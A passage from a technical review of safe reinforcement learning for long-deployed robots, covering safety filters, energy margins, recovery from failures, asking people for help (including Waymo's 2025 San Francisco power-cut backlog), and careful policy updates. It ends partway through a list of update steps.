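An alternative is to learn the filter as well. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) train a filter that avoids both failures and situations where a learned model is very uncertain. It needs little advance knowledge, and in two simulated tasks it reduced failures a hundredfold compared with established safe learning methods. The same reduction would cut the 3,208 failures of Zhou and colleagues' drone to about 32. If one in a thousand failures were irreversible, each relearning would still carry about a 3% risk of irreversible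 failure, well above the 0.2% limit for a robot with fifty relearnings ahead of it.

### How far a safe region can grow

A robot whose designers know little about its surroundings has to start in a small safe region and enlarge it. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* analyses how far the region can grow. The safe region and the robot's model of its surroundings limit each other. With an uncertain model, the robot can certify only a few actions as safe, because it has to allow for every outcome the model permits, and a small safe region provides little data for improving the model.

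The proposed algorithm alternates between the two:

1. Find the largest set of situations and actions from which the robot can stay safe whatever the model allows to happen.
2. Explore that set thoroughly and record what each action really does there.
3. Use those records to rule out some possible outcomes just outside the set. This requires a known limit on how quickly outcomes can differ between similar actions in similar situations.
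4. Repeat until neither the set nor the model improves.

The set never shrinks and the robot never breaks a constraint, but the robot may stop long before it has found everything that is safe. The table shows results for a simulated object that the learner controls by pushing, described by its position and speed.

| Advance knowledge | Rounds of exploration | Share of the largest possible safe set found |
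|---|---|---|
| Standard setting, with the exact limit on how outcomes differ | 8 | 100% |
| Limit overestimated by 10% | 10 | 100% |
| Limit overestimated by 16% | 2 | 1.1% |
| Limit overestimated by about 45% | 1 | 0.8% |
| Exact limit, but a smaller starting area that is known precisely | 2 | 0.4% |

Being slightly too cautious can end exploration almost at once. In this example, raising the overestimate from 10% to 16% cut the explored share from 100% to about 1%. An underestimate would be worse, since the robot could certify dangerous actions as safe. Designers seldom know the true limit for a real robot, so they have to guess high and accept the risk that the robot will barely move.

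The algorithm assumes that the same action always has the same effect, so inside the explored set it keeps only the outcome it has observed for each action. A significant change, such as the parcel robot's tyres wearing smooth, breaks this assumption. The model is then wrong about the places where the robot spends its time, even though the model's uncertainty is lowest there. Software that detects the change could increase that uncertainty again, but the safe set would then shrink and might not grow back. In a second simulated task, with a pendulum, increasing the initial uncertainty by a third reduced the explored share from 52% to 10%.

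### Energy for the way home

Research on long-duration robot teams provides a simple case in which to follow a safety filter through a change. Ames and colleagues express the need to stay within reach of a charger as a margin:

*h* = charge left − reserve − energy needed to reach the charger

The filter keeps this margin above zero and otherwise lets the robot carry out its task. *Constraint-Driven Coordinated Control of Multi-Robot Systems* (Notomista and Egerstedt, 2018) treats survival as a hard constraint and the task as a soft one, so a robot that cannot satisfy both gives up the task.

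Other researchers have extended the idea. *Enabling Safety for Aerial Robots* (2025) describes a filter that checks whether a drone can still return to its charging station before it continues. It also describes a version for several drones sharing one station, which leaves enough time between their visits. *Energy-Constrained Resilient Multi-Robot Coverage Control* (2025) accounts for the constant energy drain from sensing and hovering. Because of this drain, a hovering drone uses up its margin while it decides what to do, unlike a parked wheeled robot.

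Suppose the parcel robot now works on a large estate. It has 60 watt-hours (Wh) left and is 1,000 metres from its charger. Driving takes 0.04 Wh per metre, and its designers want it to arrive with 10 Wh in reserve. The trip home needs 40 Wh, so the margin is

60 − 10 − 40 = +10 Wh

Then heavy rain turns the ground to mud, and driving takes twice as much energy. The trip home now needs 80 Wh, so the true margin is

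60 − 10 − 80 = −30 Wh

The filter still uses the old figure of 0.04 Wh per metre and still calculates a margin of +10 Wh. It would even allow the robot to go farther away. Suppose instead that the robot happens to turn for home at once:

| Distance to the charger | Charge left | Margin the filter calculates | True margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 60 Wh | +10 Wh | −30 Wh |
| 750 m | 40 Wh | 0 Wh | −30 Wh |
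| 500 m | 20 Wh | −10 Wh | −30 Wh |
| 250 m | 0 Wh | −20 Wh | −30 Wh |

The filter's battery reading is correct, so its error shows up eventually. But its margin does not reach zero until the robot is 750 metres from the charger with enough charge for only 500, so the robot stops 250 metres short. The robot followed its safety rule throughout, but it could no longer get back to the charger by the time the margin reached zero.

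Notomista and Egerstedt warn that detailed model assumptions are likely to fail over long deployments, which is partly why they prefer simple constraints to finely optimised plans. A constraint on energy is less fragile than an optimised route, but it still relies on a model of how much energy driving takes. In an experiment that Ames and colleagues describe, six ground robots monitored an area for much longer than one battery charge lasts, while recharging and avoiding two other robots. Their batteries were simulated, so the experiment could not show what happens when the energy model is wrong.

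### When a guarantee survives a change

If the designers had assumed 0.08 Wh per metre from the start, the mud would not have stranded the robot. With 60 Wh left, the filter would have kept it within 625 metres of the charger instead of 1,250, and the filter's assumption would still have been true after the rain. The robot could then have relearned how to drive, trying both good and bad ways of driving, and the filter would have sent it home in time. The robot would still have needed a way to drive home using no more than 0.08 Wh per metre.

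This is the best case for the objection that advance knowledge can make relearning safe. The filter's guarantee does not depend on the policy, so it holds even while the policy is changing and most of its attempts are poor. With a valid filter, a drone could make 20,336 attempts, the number Zhou and colleagues' drone needed, without crashing. For changes within the margin, the robot risks only time and energy when it learns by trial and error.

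In dry weather, the extra margin is useless and halves the robot's range. If the mud tripled consumption instead of doubling it, even the wider margin would be too small. The energy filter also does nothing to stop the robot from sinking into the mud, because a filter prevents only the failures its designers specified. Some changes also remove the actions that a filter relies on. For example, a drone that has lost a rotor may have no command left that satisfies the barrier condition, however wide its margin was.

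Researchers are looking for safety guarantees that adapt to changing conditions. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that constrained methods typically assume conditions that stay the same or change slowly. It proposes that a robot avoid situations in which it could not adapt quickly enough if conditions changed. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* proposes generating new constraints from a forecast of conditions. The estate robot could then turn back when it started to rain, rather than when its battery ran low. Both ideas replace the assumption that nothing changes with an assumption about how things change. This helps with rain, which a robot can predict, but helps less with a bearing that breaks without warning.

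The table summarises the assumptions and gives an example of a change that would break each guarantee.

| Method | Guarantee | Main assumptions | A change that would break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety critic (Bharadhwaj and colleagues) | With high probability, a limit on the chance of failure; total failures grow no faster than the square root of experience | The critic's estimates of danger are accurate or too high | A heavier load makes movements that the critic rates as safe topple the robot |
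| Safe prior policy (Wendl and colleagues) | With high probability, expected cost within budget in every run | The prior policy is safe from any state; the model's uncertainty is right; the robot gets a fresh start for each run | The steering jams, so the prior policy fails too |
| Many sampled models (Vignola and colleagues) | With high probability, expected cost within budget in every run | One sampled model is close to the truth; one policy is safe on all the initial models; the robot gets a fresh start for each run | A motor loses more power than any of the models allows for |
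| Safety filter (Ames and colleagues; Oh and colleagues) | The robot never leaves the safe region | The model is accurate, or its error is within the margin; a safe action always exists | Ice makes the stopping distance eight times as long |
| Growing safe region (*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*) | No violations while the region expands | The first model includes the truth; some safe starting area exists; outcomes differ only within a known limit; the same action always has the same effect | Worn tyres make ground slippery that the robot has already explored |
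| Energy filter (Ames and colleagues; Notomista and Egerstedt) | The robot always has enough charge to reach a charger | Energy use per metre stays below the assumed figure; the way back is open | Mud doubles the energy needed per metre |

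## Recovering from failures and asking people for help

A significant change can break any of these guarantees, so a long-running robot has to be prepared to fail. The last premise of the argument against relying on reinforcement learning alone is that a robot is no longer persistently autonomous after a failure it can't undo. The strength of that premise depends on how many failures a robot can undo by itself, and on whether asking for help with the others ends its autonomy.

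### Turning irreversible failures into task failures

Whether a failure is irreversible depends partly on the robot's skills. A four-legged robot that falls on its back is stuck if it can't get up. Researchers used reinforcement learning in simulation to teach ANYmal, a dog-sized robot, to recover from falls (VentureBeat, 2019). A controller chose whether the robot should right itself, stand up or walk. For a robot with these skills, a fall is only a task failure, as long as nothing breaks.

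Such skills could make relearning much safer. A robot that relearns fifty times, with a 2% risk each time of a failure it can't recover from, has about a 36% chance of avoiding such a failure altogether. If it could learn to recover from nine in ten of those failures, the risk would drop to 0.2% each time, and its chance of avoiding an unrecoverable failure would rise to about 90%.

Robots can also adapt to some damage. In 2015, Cully and colleagues showed this with a six-legged walking robot. Before it set out, their software used a simulation of the undamaged robot to map thousands of gaits and predict how fast each should be. After the robot lost the use of a leg, it tried a promising gait, measured the result, updated the predicted speeds of similar gaits and tried again. Within about two minutes, it found a gait that worked. Some newer policies adapt without a separate search, as the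 LocoFormer policy did when researchers locked a four-legged robot's knee.

Neither robot repaired anything. This kind of recovery works when the undamaged parts can still do the job and the robot can survive a few bad attempts. A walking robot can often survive them, but a drone that has just lost a rotor may get only one attempt.

### Practising without resets

Most reinforcement learning experiments return the robot to its starting position after each attempt. A simulator does this instantly, but with a physical robot, a person may have to do it thousands of times.

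One alternative is to train a second policy that undoes the work of the first. Stanford's *RL for Robots* (2025), a lecture on autonomous learning, describes the basic method, in which a forward policy attempts the task for a set number of steps, then a backward policy tries to return everything to the starting position, and both learn from the results. A robot can also practise a cycle of tasks, each of which sets up the next. For example, it can put a cup in a coffee machine, take it out, put it back on the shelf and practise cleaning up any spill.

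The lecture recommends discarding the backward policy after training. But keeping it makes sense for a robot that will be alone for months, because the robot may need to return to a familiar situation at any time.

The backward policy can also provide a warning. The method in *Leave no Trace* (2017) estimates how well the backward policy would do from the situation an action leads to. If a return looks doubtful, the robot abandons the attempt before taking that action. The parcel robot could then turn round at the edge of the mud. However, the estimate comes from past experience, so it may wrongly predict an easy return after the robot's tyres have worn smooth.

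A robot that has failed also has to decide where to return to. Suppose the parcel robot has slid into a ditch halfway across the yard and can still climb out. It could go back to the last firm ground, which is close but may lead it into the ditch again, or all the way to the depot, which wastes time. The second part of Zhou's dissertation proposes an algorithm for such cases. Its *multi-state recovery* strategy helps the robot deal with failures that have already happened, and its *failure-prevention* strategy learns from failures that other methods usually ignore.

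Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Reset-Free Reinforcement Learning via Multi-State Recovery and Failure Prevention for Autonomous Robots*, describe an algorithm in which the robot first corrects its behaviour in the situation where it failed, then chooses the earlier state from which it can relearn most efficiently. To prevent failures, it predicts which actions would be unsafe in particular states and excludes them. In simulations and on real robots, the algorithm significantly reduced the number of failures and resets during learning.

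This partly fills the gap in Zhou's 2019 strategy, which made relearning rarer but hardly any safer. However, the reduction doesn't guarantee safety, and a robot must survive a failure to learn from it.

Preventing a failure and recovering from one are different abilities, although researchers often call both "recovery". Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, point out that many recovery policies take over before anything has gone wrong. Their method combines failure prediction with learned recovery behaviour. On real robots, it reduced failures that needed a person's help, such as spilled water or broken glass, by 73.1% and improved performance by 11.3%. If each relearning carried a 2% risk of failure, the same reduction would raise the chance of getting through fifty relearnings without a failure from 36% to about 76%, but many operators would still find the remaining risk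 too high.

### Recognising a dead end

A robot can get stuck without breaking anything, for example by pushing a cup out of reach. If it can't tell that it's stuck, it may go on practising pointlessly until somebody notices. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) presents PAINT, a method for training a robot to detect such states, avoid them and call a person.

A small neural network estimates the probability that the robot can still get back to where it started. When the estimate falls below 50%, the robot asks a person for a reset. That person also labels the robot's recent record so the network can learn which states were dead ends.

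The labelling takes little work. A robot that is truly stuck stays stuck, so the person only has to find the point in each record after which return was no longer possible. The software asks about the middle of the record, then about the middle of whichever half must contain that point, and so on. For a record of 1,000 steps, about ten answers are enough.

The software teaches the policy to avoid dead ends by replacing the reward there with one slightly below the lowest ordinary reward. Suppose the lowest ordinary reward is −1, the replacement is −1.1 and the discount factor is 0.99. Being stuck forever then has a value of −1.1/(1 − 0.99) = −110, while the worst future outside a dead end has a value of −100.

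Xie and colleagues tested PAINT in simulation. The robots needed 80 resets on a task that involved moving a mug around a table and 124 on one that involved inserting a peg. That is about one reset for every 25,000 steps, up to 15 times fewer than earlier methods needed. In a maze with trenches, a person had to answer about 3,260 questions to label 200,000 states.

These figures are good for a laboratory, where people can stop watching and wait to be called. They would be disastrous for a robot on its own, because most of the resets followed irreversible failures. PAINT calls for help when it predicts that the robot is already stuck, and the robot has to get stuck several times before PAINT learns to recognize this. Xie and colleagues also warn that if dead ends appear only late in training, the network may classify them as safe, which would delay the call. A robot beyond the reach of a rescuer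 needs something closer to the *Leave no Trace* method, with a warning before the dangerous step.

### How much human help robots need while they learn

Many of the best results with real robot arms come from reinforcement learning with a person standing by. In a widely used method called HiL-SERL, an operator watches the arm practise, takes over when it stops making progress, and guides it back on track. The learner uses these corrections as examples. Researchers usually report the *intervention rate*, the share of practice steps during which the person was in control.

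*UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) automates most of these corrections. A neural network estimates how close the robot is to finishing, on a scale from 0 to 1. The software compares recent progress with an expected rate:

risk = (1 − current estimate) × sum of recent shortfalls in progress

Suppose the expected progress is 0.02 per step, and the progress estimate changed by +0.01, 0 and −0.01 over the last three steps. The shortfalls of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 add up to 0.06. (The real method gives older steps less weight.) If the estimate is now 0.3, the risk is 0.7 × 0.06 = 0.042. If it is 0.9, the risk is only 0.006, because the robot has nearly finished. When the risk is high enough, the software searches earlier corrections for a similar situation, picks a good position that the robot reached afterwards, and steers the arm towards it.

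In June 2026, Deng and colleagues reported 57% fewer human interventions than with HiL-SERL and 8.6% higher average success. In October, a team including some of the same researchers published an improved version, *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), and compared it with the original. The table shows each study's averages over five tasks.

| Study | Method | Success after training | Practice steps under human control |
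|---|---|---|---|
| June | HiL-SERL | 81% | 34.3% |
| | HiL-SERL with *Failure-Aware RL* | 77% | 24.6% |
| | HiL-SERL with UniIntervene | 88% | 14.6% |
| October | HiL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| | AutoSERL, which learns corrections from one demonstration | 73.7% | 14.3% |
| | UniIntervene | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| | UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |

The 8.6% is a relative increase, and the actual difference is seven percentage points. With 100 test attempts per method, that difference could easily be due to chance, and in the October study UniIntervene had the same success rate as HiL-SERL. The reduction in human control was much more consistent, at 57% in June and 65% in October.

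Intervention rates are hard to compare between studies. Two teams used HiL-SERL to train the same type of arm to wipe a whiteboard, but the operator controlled the arm for 30.5% of the steps in the June study and 63.1% in the October study. The operators may account for part of the difference, because each decides when the arm needs help.

UniIntervene++ reduced human control to almost nothing. In its longest training run, a person controlled the arm for about 24 seconds out of 131 minutes. The software learns to choose among the policy being trained, a controller that steers the arm back to a demonstrated path, and a program that plans the task's movements from the estimated positions of objects. It periodically runs the policy unassisted to check how much help it still needs. In one task that involved moving a ring, the policy's share of control grew from 36% to 91% as its success rate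 rose from zero to 88%.

The robot still had some form of help, mostly from software, during 56% of practice steps. When Lin and colleagues removed the task program and did not let people step in, the final success rate was zero on both tasks they tested. The method therefore depends on a program that already encodes much of the task, and a robot may not have such a program after an unforeseen change.

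The intervention rate also leaves out the time people spend watching. In the October study, a person stood ready to take over, and did so mainly early in training, when the policy could move the arm into unsafe positions. Those brief interventions may have prevented the most serious failures. For a robot working alone, how often it would have come to harm without a person matters more than the share of steps a person controlled.

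### What asking for help can guarantee

Plaut, Zhu and Russell proposed a mathematical model of a robot that can ask for help. At each step, the robot meets a new situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, which here means any irreparable harm. The robot's chance of getting through the whole run is the product of these probabilities:

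chance of no catastrophe = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × …

The robot never observes the probabilities, so it can learn only from the mentor's answers. As runs get longer, the goal is for its chance of avoiding catastrophe to approach the mentor's and for the share of steps on which it asks for help to approach zero.

The first goal is stricter than the usual standard for learning algorithms. A learner that makes 10 mistakes in its first 100 steps and 100 in its first 10,000 has reduced its error rate from 10% to 1%, which is good by the usual standard. But if any mistake can be fatal, each of the last 90 is as dangerous as any of the first 10.

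The robot also needs some way to apply an answer to situations it hasn't asked about. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*, which means that advice for one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one:

added risk from reusing an answer ≤ L × distance between the two situations

The constant L says how quickly advice goes bad as situations become less alike. The robot doesn't have to know its value.

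Even with this assumption, asking rarely is not always safe. Under the first theorem, any method whose rate of asking falls to zero has a worst case in which the robot is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor could have avoided with certainty. This happens when the mentor's answers follow no pattern that the robot can learn, for example when they switch back and forth between very similar situations. Local generalization then keeps the risk of each wrong guess small, but the robot has to guess repeatedly. With an added risk of 0.1% per step, it has less than a 1% chance of surviving 5,000 steps.

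The second theorem gives conditions under which both goals are achievable. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn. Suppose a caretaker watches the parcel robot through a camera and lets it onto the lawn only when the moisture reading is below some limit. The robot knows there is a limit, but not what it is. If the caretaker has said yes at 30 and no at 50, the robot needs to ask only about readings in between. A yes at 42 narrows the range to 42–50. Each further answer narrows it more, so the robot asks less and less often, and it never has to drive into the mud to learn the limit.

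Even this simple rule is too hard to learn in the worst case. An opponent who chose the readings could always pick one from the range where the robot is still uncertain, so the robot could never stop asking. The theorem therefore covers such rules only if the readings are reasonably spread out. For example, suppose no part of the scale gets more than twice as many readings as it would if they were spread evenly. Once the uncertain range has shrunk to 1% of the scale, the robot then has to ask on at most 2% of trips.

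This addresses the Heaven or Hell problem, because a robot that doesn't know which of two tracks ends in a bog can ask somebody who does. But the theorem guarantees only that the robot will be almost as safe as its mentor, so if the caretaker misjudges the lawn, the robot will too. The mentor must also answer every question before the robot has to act.

A significant change can also undermine the second theorem, which requires that the mentor's policy stay the same and that the robot's description of its situation include whatever matters for safety. If worn tyres make the lawn dangerous at a reading of 42 but the robot doesn't measure tyre wear, it will keep relying on the old answer. If it does measure tyre wear, it will treat the situation as unfamiliar and ask again.

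### Getting work done as well as staying safe

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut et al., 2025) extended the theory to robots that also have to earn rewards. In this version, each action affects the situations that follow, some mistakes are permanent, and nobody resets the robot. The robot may also never see exactly the same situation twice, so it can't ask about each one in turn.

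They compare the robot with a mentor who starts from the same position and then acts independently. If the robot drives off a cliff, this comparison counts all the reward it loses, because the mentor is still at the top earning rewards. Asymptotic optimality lacks this property, since an agent can achieve it even after destroying itself.

In their main theorem, Plaut and colleagues prove that, under similar conditions, the robot's average shortfall per step and its rate of asking for help both approach zero. The robot mostly follows an ordinary learning algorithm but asks for help when a situation is unfamiliar. The researchers believe theirs may be the first proof that an agent can earn high rewards and become self-sufficient in an unknown world where some mistakes are permanent.

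Approaching zero can take a very long time. According to the theorem's bound, halving the average shortfall can take 64 times as many steps if two numbers describe each situation, and about four million times as many if ten do. The theorem shows that learning safely with a mentor is possible in principle, but not that a particular robot will need little help within a month, or within its lifetime.

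### When many robots ask at once

Low rates of asking for help suggest that one person could look after many robots. At UniIntervene++'s rate of 0.77%, 130 arms would need one person's full attention on average. Even if the arms needed help at unrelated times, two or more would need it at once about a quarter of the time. The overlap would be much worse if a single event caused them all to ask.

This happened in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of the city and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote helper that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) states that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But so many requests came at once that a backlog built up, and the waiting cars added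 to the congestion.

In a filing to California's regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. For the first few hours they had no notable problems. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose far above normal, and at about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended the service. The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, some of which had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of the stops, and people had to retrieve it after the others.

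SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, counts at least 63 retrievals, which matches Waymo's percentage. It also reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, emergency staff called Waymo's hotline 31 times and once waited 53 minutes for an answer.

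Waymo told the city that about 70 people at a time help its cars worldwide, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions*. A team that size can be more than large enough on most days and far too small on others. Suppose each of the 829 cars needs help 1% of the time, independently of the others. About eight would need it at any moment, and there would be practically no chance that more than 70 did. But if a power cut caused a fifth of the cars to need help at once, the team would receive 166 requests.

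The cars could already cross junctions where the traffic lights were out, and had done so for hours. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure".

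A change can also cut robots off from their helpers. CBS News reports that the mobile network failed in the power cut and cars lost contact with their base. Blocked cars can also block others, and a commentary from Stanford CIS points out that helpers may then have to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each request separately.

The theorems about mentors do not cover this problem, because they concern how often one robot asks for help over a long run and assume that it always gets an answer. Robots that share a policy are uncertain about the same things, so their requests are most likely to coincide after a significant change, when they most need good advice.

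Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to mark an area as having a power cut. According to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), cars in a marked area can cross dark junctions without asking a person for help. In effect, one person now answers the same question for the whole fleet. That should help in the next power cut, but other events can still strand many cars together. Clark (2026) reports in *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* that about a dozen got stuck in holiday traffic in July 2026 and some ran out of charge.

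### Whether a robot that calls for help is still autonomous

A single request for confirmation disqualifies a robot under Zhou's definition, but not under PANDORA's looser standard. Neither covers what happens while the robot waits, which often matters more than the request.

The parcel robot can stop beside the lawn and wait until the next morning for an answer, but a hovering drone can wait only as long as its battery lasts. The Waymo cars were in little danger themselves, but they stopped in places where waiting put other people at risk. A robot that calls for help can reasonably count as persistently autonomous if it rarely asks, can wait safely for as long as an answer might take, and doesn't depend on people being free when every other robot needs them too.

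It also matters whether the robot needs advice, which can be sent by radio, or rescue, which requires somebody to reach it. More than 96% of the long stops in San Francisco ended without anybody touching the car. A rover on Mars can get advice within hours if it stops at the edge of a patch of sand, but nobody can pull it out once it has sunk in. For such a robot, the fifth premise holds in full after an irreversible failure, so the robot has to ask for advice while it can still turn back.

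### Where no help can arrive in time

In *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, Thierauf and Scheutz analysed reports from about 450 dives by the deep-sea research robot Sentry, covering some 5,400 hours and more than 12,000 kilometres. They note that robots under water or in space usually can't rely on an operator to help them recover from a fault. At the very least, such a robot has to recognise that it has failed or is about to, and fail safely.

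Hardware faults were the most common cause of failure on these dives, and many failures did not end the mission. On dive 510, a methane sensor mounted on one side created uneven drag that made Sentry hard to control above 0.6 metres per second. It wandered off its planned lines but completed the survey at every height. The operators limited its speed on the following dives.

A robot could make that kind of adjustment by itself. Slowing down needs no new policy and little exploration, and it can bring the robot back within conditions its old policy can handle. Thierauf and Scheutz want robots to link the causes of a failure to the conditions in which it occurs, so that planning software can find such remedies. They observe that most existing recovery strategies are fixed responses to failures the developers anticipated. Sentry also returns to its ship after each dive, usually within a day,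 so people can inspect it and think about what went wrong, but a robot that stays down for months has to manage without that help.

Designers can also put a substitute for the mentor on board, such as a cautious fallback policy or a program like the one in UniIntervene++. The robot can consult it instantly, as often as needed and without a radio link. It can be very useful for routine difficulties, leaving people free to deal with the rest. But its answers were fixed before the robot set out, so in an unexpected situation it may assign high confidence to a response that no longer works. A person who sees pictures of the situation can work out a new response. If the robot is out of contact when such a change occurs, it is usually safest for it to stop if it can, and to put off relearning until a person has replied.

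## Updating a robot's policy while it is in service

A robot that puts off relearning still needs a policy that works, but engineers can train a new one elsewhere, test it and send it to the robot. Most of the risky attempts then happen in a simulator, or in a workshop with people nearby. A robot could adapt this way for years without experimenting on the job, as long as somebody can find out what has changed and the robot can receive the new policy.

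### Where the learning happens

Incremental learning, as Yan, Sun and colleagues (2022) call it in *Towards Long-term Autonomy*, falls between a frozen policy and one that learns constantly on the job. Like constant learning, it takes in new data over time, but people can step in, and it puts more weight on preserving old knowledge.

Updating a robot in service is least risky when it changes what the robot recognises but not how it moves. Yan and colleagues describe a robot that learns to detect people with a laser scanner. Engineers train one detector in advance, and it supplies examples to a second detector, which learns while the robot drives around as usual. Software tracks each object and combines the detectors' confidence. If one detector assigns 80% confidence that an object is a person and another assigns 60%, the odds are 4 and 1.5. The software multiplies these to get 6, or a confidence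 of about 86%. The method needs no exploration or human labelling, although wrong labels early on can cause the second detector to learn errors.

Learning new movements in service is much riskier, because the robot's failures happen while it is working. Its advantage is speed. The drone in *Learning on the Fly*, for example, needed only two or three policy updates to compensate for unfamiliar wind.

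Engineers can retrain a policy in a simulator so that most of the failures happen there instead of on the robot, but they first have to correct the simulator with data from the changed conditions. Dai and colleagues' walking robot had to collect this data while it was overloaded or slipping. Engineers can sometimes collect the data from a duplicate robot under the same load in a workshop instead.

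The third option is to learn from the records of a whole fleet. Suppose a parcel robot encounters a flooded underpass once in three years. A fleet of 500 would encounter one about every two days, so engineers could soon collect examples that a single robot might never provide. Collecting these records adds no risk because the robots would have encountered the floods anyway. But the records contain little about actions that no robot has tried, and even huge collections can have almost no examples of an ordinary condition. Yan and colleagues point out that only one of the 328,000 pictures in COCO, a standard collection for training image recognition, shows fog.

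| Where the robot's new policy comes from | Where failures happen | Typical response time | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning on the robot | At work | Seconds to hours | Rare events, and mistakes that a test would have caught |
| A simulator corrected with fresh data | Mostly in the simulator, some during data collection | Minutes to days | Anything the simulator leaves out |
| Records from a fleet | Across the fleet, during ordinary work or supervised practice | Days to weeks | Damage peculiar to one robot, and actions nobody has tried |

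### Physical Intelligence's learning cycle

The American company Physical Intelligence has published the design of a system that learns from several robots' attempts at real tasks. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes its vision-language-action model and its training method, called RECAP.

The model first learns from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many kinds of robot, and then from demonstrations of one particular task. After that, the engineers repeat a cycle:

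1. Robots attempt the task. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and sometimes take control to correct a mistake.
2. A second neural network learns from all the attempts so far to predict how many more steps the robot needs to finish. If an attempt is going to fail, it should predict a very large number.
3. The software uses these predictions to label the robot's movements as good or bad, and trains the policy on all of them with the labels attached. When the robot works, the policy's input includes the "good" label, so the policy produces movements like those that earned it.

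The label depends on the *advantage*, which measures how much better things went than expected:

advantage = steps predicted before − steps taken − steps predicted after

Suppose the network predicts that a robot folding a shirt needs 100 more steps. After 50 steps, the network predicts 30 more, so the advantage is 100 − 50 − 30 = +20. If the robot had crumpled a sleeve and the new prediction were 70, the advantage would be −20. Movements whose advantage is above a set threshold get the "good" label, as do all human corrections.

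For T-shirts and shorts, four robots made 300 attempts in each of two rounds, without human corrections. The success rate passed 90% after the first round, and by the end the robots folded 50% more items per hour. Each attempt was limited to 200 seconds, so 300 attempts take at most 17 hours of robot time, and four robots could finish a round in an afternoon. On the harder tasks of making espresso and folding varied laundry, practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The company also ran the espresso robot for 13 hours straight.

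The engineers also removed one specific fault. They laid out a T-shirt in a way that often led the robot to fold it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time.

This is strong evidence that a robot can improve from its own experience in batches, with a fixed policy during each batch. It still takes a lot of human work, since people label the results, correct mistakes and reset the scene. Real robots also still fail, though people are there to deal with the failures.

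Robots trained with RECAP explore cautiously, mostly following their current policy with some random variation. Amin and colleagues consider this reasonable when the initial policy already behaves sensibly. After a significant change, the policy may no longer behave sensibly, and people may have to demonstrate the new behaviour before practice can help.

### How repeated updates can make a policy worse

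A neural network stores all its skills in the same set of parameters, so training it for one situation can spoil its behaviour in another, a problem known as *catastrophic forgetting*. The drone in Zhou and colleagues' simulation showed a mild form of this when, after relearning for a heavy load, it used too much force for the light one it started with. A parcel robot that trains only on snow all winter could similarly perform worse on dry grass in spring.

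The usual remedy is to mix old data into the new training. Engineers can also keep several policies and switch between them, although the robot then has to recognise which one it needs.

*Loss of plasticity* is a separate problem, in which a network gradually becomes unable to learn. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on long sequences of tasks. With standard methods, the networks eventually learned new tasks no better than a shallow network. The researchers prevented this by continually resetting a small number of the least-used units to random values.

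Forgetting and loss of plasticity need different tests. Forgetting shows up as worse results on old tasks. A network that has lost plasticity may still do its old tasks well, but it needs more and more training to learn a new one, or never learns it properly. Engineers who test only current skills can therefore miss a loss of plasticity until the next significant change.

Amin and colleagues found it useful to start each round of training a large robot model from the original pre-trained model, instead of the previous round's model, and to use all the data collected for the task so far. This avoids drift over several rounds. It should also limit any loss of plasticity, because no network goes through a long series of updates. However, it requires storing all the data and repeating the training. Their results cover only the tasks the robots practised, so they don't show how well the model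 kept its other skills.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with training on examples of correct behaviour, using language models and robot models. When both methods reached similar performance on a new task, reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities better. Models forgot more when training moved their behaviour on the new task further from what it had been. Reinforcement learning makes smaller changes because it trains on behaviour the model already produces. This makes it promising for updating robots, although it still causes some forgetting.

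An update can also fail to help. In Physical Intelligence's box-folding task, the robots completed fewer boxes per hour after the first round of practice than before it. After the second round, they completed twice as many as at the start. A company that automatically released every new version would have sent its customers the worse version from the first round.

### A careful update

Suppose 500 robots deliver parcels in different towns, and several towns lay a new kind of paving that is slippery when wet, so robots start sliding off it. A careful maker could update the policy in six steps.

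1. *Reproduce the change.* Engineers lay the same paving in a test yard, wet it and run the old policy. If the robot doesn't slide, the cause may be something else, such as a bad batch of tyres. This step catches a wrong diagnosis before anyone trains a policy to fix the wrong problem.
2. *Retrain.* They correct the simulator with measurements from the yard and train a new policy on both old and new conditions. If training stalls, the network may have lost plasticity, or the robot's sensors may not be able to tell wet paving from dry.
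3. *Test old and new conditions.* The new policy has to handle the paving, but also grass, gravel and snow. This catches forgetting. About 300 trials without a failure in one condition put a 1% upper limit on the failure rate there, at 95% confidence.
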